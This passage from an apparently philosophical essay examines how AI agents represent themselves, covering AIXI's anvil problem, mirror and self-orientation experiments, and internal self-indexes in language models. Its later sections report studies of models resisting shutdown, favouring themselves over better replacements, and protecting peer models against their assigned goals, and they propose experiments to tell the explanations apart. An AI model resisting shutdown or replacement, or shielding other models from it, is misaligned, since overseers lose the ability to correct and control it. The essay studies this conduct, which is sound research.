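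Re-centring does add something, because the program considers only the robots that the modeller has listed as ones it might be driving. If it drove a third robot, C, it would keep dividing its belief between A and B however long it watched them. It could discover its mistake only by replacing its model. *Reverse-engineering the centered self* describes an agent that can switch models like this and applies it to two sets of "centering games". The model explains features of people's behaviour that alternative models miss, in particular the difficulty of searching through possible ways to represent a problem. The best case for needing more than a hidden variable therefore comes from this search, in which nobody has listed the candidates.

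### Games in which players must find themselves

De Freitas and colleagues (2023), in *Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, studied a similar problem experimentally, using several simple video games in which players had to identify themselves among a set of candidates to play well. The 124 human players were nearly optimal at this. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms were far from optimal, although they excel at much more complex games.

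An agent can still protect itself without first identifying itself. In the two-robot example, a learner that always covers its switch gets 7 out of a possible 8.5 without ever learning which robot it drives. Self-identification matters more when the candidates behave differently or when the correct candidate keeps changing, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest that this ability lets people cope flexibly with new settings.

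*Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* (2024) describes a system explicitly designed to find itself in a new game. It first detects what the player controls on the screen, and only then works out how to move and what the other objects do.

More recent language models can learn new games without a component designed to find the player. In *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), eight reasoning models played the same twelve games that 32 people had played in a brain scanner. The models received the colours and positions of the objects but no labels, so they had to work out the rules by playing. In one run of a game, DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned at length at the start of each attempt and whenever it met a new kind of interaction, but only briefly during routine play.

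Most of the models took about as many steps as people did to win a level for the first time. On a scale where 0 means the distribution of steps matches the human one exactly, the models scored between 0.28 and 0.65, while the two deep reinforcement learning agents scored above 3. The models solved between 11 and 65 per cent of the levels, compared with 75 per cent for people. These figures cover the whole process of learning a game, so they do not separately measure how well the models find themselves.

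Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested that more directly. Eight models that process both images and text each steered a body around a simulated room, using a first-person view that never showed the body. To succeed, a model had to see its body's colour in an unlabelled mirror and go to the cube of the same colour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 91 per cent of trials, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 71 per cent and Ministral 3 14B in 10 per cent.

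Another version had up to six other bodies, some the same colour as the model's own. This was meant to make the model find the reflection that responded to its movements, much as Ismael and Pollock's machine had to find its hands. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right cube in 71 per cent of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 67 per cent. Gemma4 26B saw the mirror in 95 per cent of trials but succeeded in only 19 per cent. The standard errors are as large as 11 percentage points, so these results do not reliably rank the leading models, and stronger models have come out since.

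Two control conditions make the successes harder to interpret. When Ziliotto and colleagues removed the mirror, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still succeeded in 52 per cent of trials, although it could not see its colour. It named a colour for its own body in every one of those trials. A model can therefore make confident statements about itself without evidence. When the instructions included a false statement about the body's colour, the same model's success rate fell to 14 per cent, even though the mirror was visible in every trial. In this it resembled Teller's repainted robot, which still answers to "red" because that is the colour stored in its register.

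Ziliotto and colleagues present their results as evidence of a functional ability, not of self-awareness, and add that the models may rely on what they learned about mirrors in training. The successes suggest that some current systems can estimate something like the hidden variable in the two-robot example. The successes do not show whether this estimate is a de se belief, for the same reasons that the POMDP does not.

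### The anvil problem

The program that drove A or B was uncertain about its body, but nothing threatened the program itself. In a real robot, the computer that makes the choices is also an object that can break.

AIXI cannot fully represent itself as part of its environment, a limitation known as the *anvil problem*. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes AIXI's actions as input and produces percepts. Such a program might describe a room containing a metal box that is in fact the computer running AIXI. But in the hypothesis, the actions enter the room from outside, and they would keep arriving even if an anvil flattened the box. AIXI therefore has no built-in reason to treat this box differently from any other, and it might drop an anvil on it to see what happens.

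No hypothesis that AIXI considers can be completely right about the box. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer could simulate a box that really ran AIXI.

A defender of AIXI can reply that an approximately correct hypothesis would be enough. One of AIXI's programs might imply that commands have no effect once something crushes the box. If small knocks to the box had already made the robot's arm jerk, AIXI could come to favour that program and keep anvils away. It would be protecting its own hardware because it had learned a connection between the box and the arm, without representing the box as itself. But it would have to learn that connection from minor damage before an accident destroyed it.

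The reply works better for damage to a motor than for damage to the computer. AIXI's history contains the commands it sends, so what happens between a command and the movement is part of the environment, and AIXI can learn about a motor failure. Damage to the computer can change the commands themselves, but AIXI's formula assumes that it will always choose the best available action.

Suppose a robot can take a short cut through a workshop, which is worth an extra 1. Falling tools there will damage its computer, which will then issue commands at random. Its remaining deliveries are worth 9 if it chooses well and 2 if it chooses at random. A formula that assumes good choices later values the short cut at 1 + 9 = 10, compared with 9 for the long way round, so the robot goes through the workshop. The short cut is really worth 1 + 2 = 3, and the formula overvalues it through the same mistake that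 led the Q-learning agent to drink the whisky.

Ring and Orseau's agents avoid this assumption because their code is part of the environment, which can read and overwrite it. After each action, the code the environment has left in place chooses the next one. To value an action correctly, the agent has to predict what that code will be and what it will do. Such an agent would give the short cut a value of 3 and go the long way round, much as empirical Sarsa learned to avoid the whisky.

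The box now matters to the agent only because of the code inside it. If a technician copied the code to another machine before crushing the box, and the copy chose the next action, the agent would have lost nothing by this standard. But the model still specifies which piece of code will act next. Suppose instead that the environment contained two identical copies of the code, each able to protect itself, and would soon overwrite one. A copy with no information about which one it was would face the same choice as the program that drove A or B.

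## Self-representation in trained language models and what it means for the theorems

The program that drove robot A or robot B had to work out from camera images which one it was driving. A language-model agent usually gets this information from text. Its developer writes something like "you are the assistant running on this server", and the agent may later receive a message that "you" are about to be shut down. Such an agent consists of a trained model and a *harness*, the program that gives the model messages and tool results and carries out the commands in the model's output.

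The harness largely fills the role of the coffee robot's action set, since it determines which files and programs the model's commands reach. But the model learns about a planned shutdown only from text. If it reads a notice that Atlas-2 will be shut down but has not read that it is Atlas-2, it will not recognise that the notice refers to it, just as R7 did not recognise itself on the corridor camera.

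### What "you" could refer to

Even a notice addressed to "you" can leave unclear what will end. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, lists several things a chatbot's "I" could refer to: the trained network, the process running it, all the instances serving different users, the one instance serving this user, or a single conversation. A chatbot that says "I am still learning" must mean something that outlasts the conversation, because user feedback can only affect later training. If it denies having said something it said in another window, it means only the present conversation. Shanahan thinks users and models can move between these senses, and that it is a mistake to ask which one is correct.

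Stopping a process leaves the trained network intact, and another process can continue a saved conversation. A model that is trying to finish a task has a reason to preserve only what the task depends on, which may not include the process, the network or the conversation. An MDP avoids this ambiguity about what counts as shutdown because the modeller defines Off by what the agent's actions can still achieve.

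### A mark on the model's own messages

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, in which a template labels each message as coming from the system prompt, the user or the assistant, which is the model's own role. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same 150 neutral descriptions, none containing "I" or "you", in each role and compared the internal states of 25 open-weight models.

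The researchers looked for layers of the network in which the assistant version stood apart from the user and system versions. For each version, they divided the distance between the other two by that version's average distance from them, so a low ratio means that the version stands apart. For example, if the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 8 units from each, the ratio is 2/8, or 0.25, for the assistant version and 8/5, or 1.6, for the user version. A layer counts if the assistant version has the lowest ratio in at least 80 per cent of the test texts, and a model counts if it has such a layer beyond the first third of the network.

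Thirteen of the 25 models met this standard, and Li and colleagues call the difference a *self-index*. They then asked each model who had written the message. Seven models recognised their own messages, answering "you" clearly more often for those than for the others. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave that answer with probability 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the rest. All seven had the self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this would be 0.004, since only 1,716 of the 480,700 possible sets of seven models contain only models with the index.

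Li and colleagues edited the index in six of the seven models to test whether it causes the recognition. They replaced a few components of the internal state for an assistant message with the corresponding components for the same text presented as a user message. The models then said "you" at most 7 per cent of the time. The reverse edit made them claim user messages as their own, though the effect was small in one model. The edited models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers.

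The index also affects decisions. In a guessing game, one message announces that its writer has chosen a secret number. If the message is in the assistant's role, the model should wait for a guess, and if it is in the user's role, the model should make one. Removing the index made gpt-oss-120b switch from waiting to guessing in every game under one set of instructions. The effect varied across models, and the same edit never changed Qwen3.8-27B's behavior when it answered without written reasoning.

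This game resembles Perry's supermarket case. The model reads that the writer of a certain message has chosen the number, and to act correctly it must treat itself as that writer. On Molyneux and Teller's account, a state that makes this connection functions as a de se belief. But the index only marks a message as the assistant's and doesn't stand for the model.

"Own" also has a limited meaning here, because the models had not written the texts. The template labelled them as the assistant's, and a model that claimed one was relying on that label. Formatting also affected the results. When Qwen3.8-27B answered without reasoning, its probability of claiming its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10 after Li and colleagues removed an empty reasoning block that the template adds to assistant messages. With reasoning, it still claimed 63 per cent of them.

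Li and colleagues found that some models have an internal basis for distinguishing their own role. The researchers did not test shutdown, and their results do not show that the models use this basis when something threatens them.

### Signals for self without human language

Language models learn from text full of people saying "I", so their first-person sentences may just copy ours. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, avoided this problem by training small networks that had never seen human language. Two agents play a cooperative game of ten steps. Each agent has a private state with three possible values, which it sees only at the first step. Both agents must act on both states. At each step, an agent can send one of six symbols or stay silent.

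The symbols had no meaning at the start, but after training they mostly encoded the sender's own state. Communication raised the agents' accuracy about their partner's state from 33 to 91 per cent. Different pairs developed different codes. The agents also remembered their own state after it disappeared from view, as the task required.

Wu and Xiao call these symbols indexical because a stable rule links each one to the state of whoever sends it, but none of them means "I". The receiver already knows which agent is sending, so a symbol can mean "state 2" without referring to the sender, just as a Z-lander can say "raining" without mentioning Z-land.

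In another version, each agent received a copy of its last message, which random noise sometimes changed. If the copy did not match what the agent had meant to send, the agent became more likely to speak again, even though speaking reduced its reward. A forced mismatch raised this probability by 23 percentage points. When the copy came from a different round of the game, a mismatch had almost no effect.

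Wu and Xiao then gave the agents both players' messages in random order, without labels. Changing an agent's own message raised its chance of speaking by 24 points, compared with 7 points for its partner's message. The agents had learned to tell the two apart, much as the people in the self-orienting games learned which figure they controlled. An agent can do this by remembering what it meant to say, without a separate symbol for itself.

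Task pressure alone can therefore produce some self-monitoring. But the game includes no shutdown, and agents trained without the copies communicated almost as well as those trained with them. Self-monitoring developed where the environment made it useful, and any self-representation that helps an agent stay on may develop in the same way.

### Shutdown tests and the effect of wording

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported in 2025 that some language-model agents resisted shutdown. In their test, a model works through a series of maths problems and is then told that requesting the next one will trigger a shutdown. If it allows the shutdown, it leaves the task unfinished.

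The instructions make a large difference. In a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Pro requested the next problem immediately in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs when it had received no advance warning. The figure rose to 84 per cent with an instruction to allow a shutdown, and to 100 per cent when that instruction took priority over everything else. It stayed at 100 per cent when the model also read that a newer model would replace it. Only an immediate request counted as compliance, so a model that looked around first counted as not complying. Other attempts to clarify the instructions worked less well.

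Another kind of test compares a model's choices about itself with its choices about others. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) reports a test of 23 models on 1,000 decisions about whether to replace an AI system with one that had slightly better test scores. Each model considered every case twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of cases in which the model recommended keeping the current system when it was that system, but switching when it was the replacement.

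The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the models were above 40 per cent. Most of the inconsistency came from the first role. Models in use often cited switching costs that they dismissed when they were the replacement. More reasoning reduced the rate. For gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 69.8 per cent at low effort to 37.9 per cent at high effort.

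The two versions of each case contain the same facts about the two systems and differ in which one the prompt calls "you". They are a practical version of Lewis's two gods, who agreed on every fact about their world. A model that cared only about which system was better would give the same answer to both versions.

But a reversal need not show that a model is concerned for itself. The model might treat "you are the deployed system" as an instruction to speak for that system, much as a lawyer speaks for a client without believing she is that client. Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge as neutral outsiders, but that version had no system prompt. A closer comparison would assign the model to advise the old system's owners, so that it had a side to take without being the system at risk.

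Wording affected these results as well. The table gives the rates for Qwen3-30B-Instruct.

| Added to the prompt | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|
| nothing | 76.6% |
| the developers will also ask a competitor | 81.4% |
| the new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% |
| put the company's interests before your own | 48.3% |
| accept replacement | 32.1% |

Migliarini and colleagues conclude from the third row that models resist a break in identity. Another explanation, which doesn't involve identity, is that a fine-tuned version of the same system is likely to be easier to install. If the model recommends the upgrade for that reason as the old system, it doesn't contradict what it says as the new one.

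A low rate can also be misleading. In a test with real model names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by systems with worse scores. It may have been consistent because it deferred to any proposed replacement without weighing the evidence.

### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes tests in which a model could protect another model from shutdown. All eight models did so in some cases, at rates of up to 99 per cent, even though this conflicted with their assigned goal. They protected cooperative peers more often than uncooperative ones, and they showed stronger self-preservation when a peer was present. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting the peer. The models learned about their relationship with the peer from documents they read during the task.

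A model can protect a peer without representing itself as in danger, so behaviour that looks like self-preservation may be part of a wider tendency to protect agents. Another Fortune article (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that models may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Four models protected a human employee who might be fired about as much as an AI that might be shut down, which fits this suggestion.

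Because the peer had worked well with the model making the decision, the model may be protecting "the agent that helped me". That thought is de se even though the threatened system is someone else. One could test this by giving the peer an equally good record of working with a third system instead. If the protection stayed the same, the model would be responding to the peer's record rather than to its own relationship with the peer.

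### Explanations of the resistance

Researchers have offered several explanations, which can overlap.

The first explanation is that the model resists because shutdown would leave its task unfinished. This fits the maths test, since Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. A model that resists in order to finish its task is doing what Omohundro and Russell predicted. Task completion is therefore an alternative to valuing survival for its own sake, but not to self-preservation in general, as people sometimes suggest. To resist for this reason, the model needs to predict that the answers will not arrive if a certain process stops, and it could do that without representing the process as itself.

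This explanation works less well for peer-preservation, where the models acted against the goals they had received.

A second explanation is that the instructions are ambiguous. The model is instructed to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, but the instructions don't make clear which takes priority. On this explanation, the model must interpret "you" as the system receiving the instructions, as it must for any request, but it doesn't need a desire to continue.

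A model that complies with clearer instructions may still have an instrumental reason to resist shutdown. A large enough penalty for blocking shutdown would deter the coffee robot, but the robot would still have the same reason to prevent it. A model that always complies when its instructions give shutdown priority could be weighing its options in the same way.

A third possibility is that a model continues a shutdown scene the way such scenes usually go in the human writing it learned from, where many characters plead for their lives. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that prompts with more context increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and attributes this to the influence of human writing about survival. Shanahan describes a chatbot as playing a role, or more exactly as maintaining several possible characters at once.

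Some tests encourage this kind of storytelling. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) asks models to give the thoughts they would show to users and the "true inner thoughts" that nobody will ever know. A second model judges whether a self-preservation instinct drove the decision. But a character's private thoughts are also part of a story, and the judge sees only the text.

If the story explanation is right, the model produces first-person sentences because they suit the character, so "I don't want to die" is weak evidence of a de se desire in the model. The behaviour can still be harmful, because the harness carries out a character's commands like any others.

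The remaining explanation is self-concern, in which the model treats the fact that it is the threatened system as a reason to resist, apart from any effect on its task. Of the four explanations, only this one requires a de se desire.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) comes close to testing it through training. One set of training examples taught a model to argue for its own continued operation, with a personal stake in the outcome. Another set also recommended continued operation, but cited practical losses, such as unfinished work, instead of a personal stake. In 36 new scenarios, the examples with the personal stake produced the strongest self-preservation.

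First-person training therefore seems to have some effect beyond that of impersonal reasons. But the judge scored reasoning as well as actions, so a model could get a higher score by talking more about itself. One conversation scored 8 out of 10 even though the model neither refused nor deceived anyone.

### How far the theorems apply

When we renamed Shutdown "Locked Library", Turner and colleagues' proof still held because it uses only the connections between states. Language models also respond to the names. Telling a model that its successor is a competitor can change its answer even if the consequences are the same. To apply the theorems, we would first have to know how the model interprets the prompt, including which system it takes "you" to mean.

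Turner and Tadepalli's extension to agents that are not optimal may fit language models better, because a prompt can retarget a model from one outcome to another. But if a model complies with shutdown whatever its task, changing the task does not retarget it away from shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar's result for trained agents assumes a learned goal, whereas a language-model agent may get a new goal with each prompt.

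Where the task explanation holds, the informal argument applies directly, and the goal comes from the prompt.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Li and colleagues' guessing game suggests a suitable design. Suppose the writer of a message says it will be switched off in five minutes. In half the runs, the message appears in the model's own role. In the other half, the same text comes from a second AI system in the user's role. The model can ask an operator to give the writer more time, and the request works equally well for either system.

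This last feature matters because without it, a model might need to know which system it was just to choose an effective action. Like the guard in the two-robot example, a model with an impersonal goal could protect the writer without finding out whether it was the writer.

The experimenters would also vary the task, the instructions and the style of the notice. For each explanation, the table shows what should reduce the requests for more time.

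| Explanation | Change that should reduce the requests |
|---|---|
| task completion | another system will finish the writer's task |
| ambiguous instructions | the instructions say that shutdown comes first |
| learned stories | the notice uses plain language with no survival theme |
| self-concern | the writer is the other system |

Suppose that a backup is available and that the instructions and notice are clear. If the model produces a request for more time in 40 per cent of runs when it is the writer and in 15 per cent when the other system is, the 25-point difference depends on the model being the writer. The experimenters could then remove the self-index, the internal mark that the model uses to recognise its own messages, from the model's message. If the rate fell from 40 to 15 per cent, the difference would depend on that mark.

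That result would support self-concern. The model might have learned the concern from human stories, but that wouldn't show that the concern is absent. Stories would be a competing explanation only if the difference disappeared when the notice no longer resembled a story.

The existing results overlap too little to show whether the self-index matters for shutdown. Only three models appear in both Li and colleagues' study and that of Migliarini and colleagues. The two that recognise their own messages, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, had self-preservation rates of 54.8 and 51.5 per cent. Phi-4, which has the index but does not recognise its own messages, had a rate of 27.5 per cent. The three models also differ in many other ways.

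The twelve models without the index would make a useful comparison. If they resisted shutdown in the maths test as often as the others, resistance in that test would not depend on the index, though they might still represent themselves in some other way.
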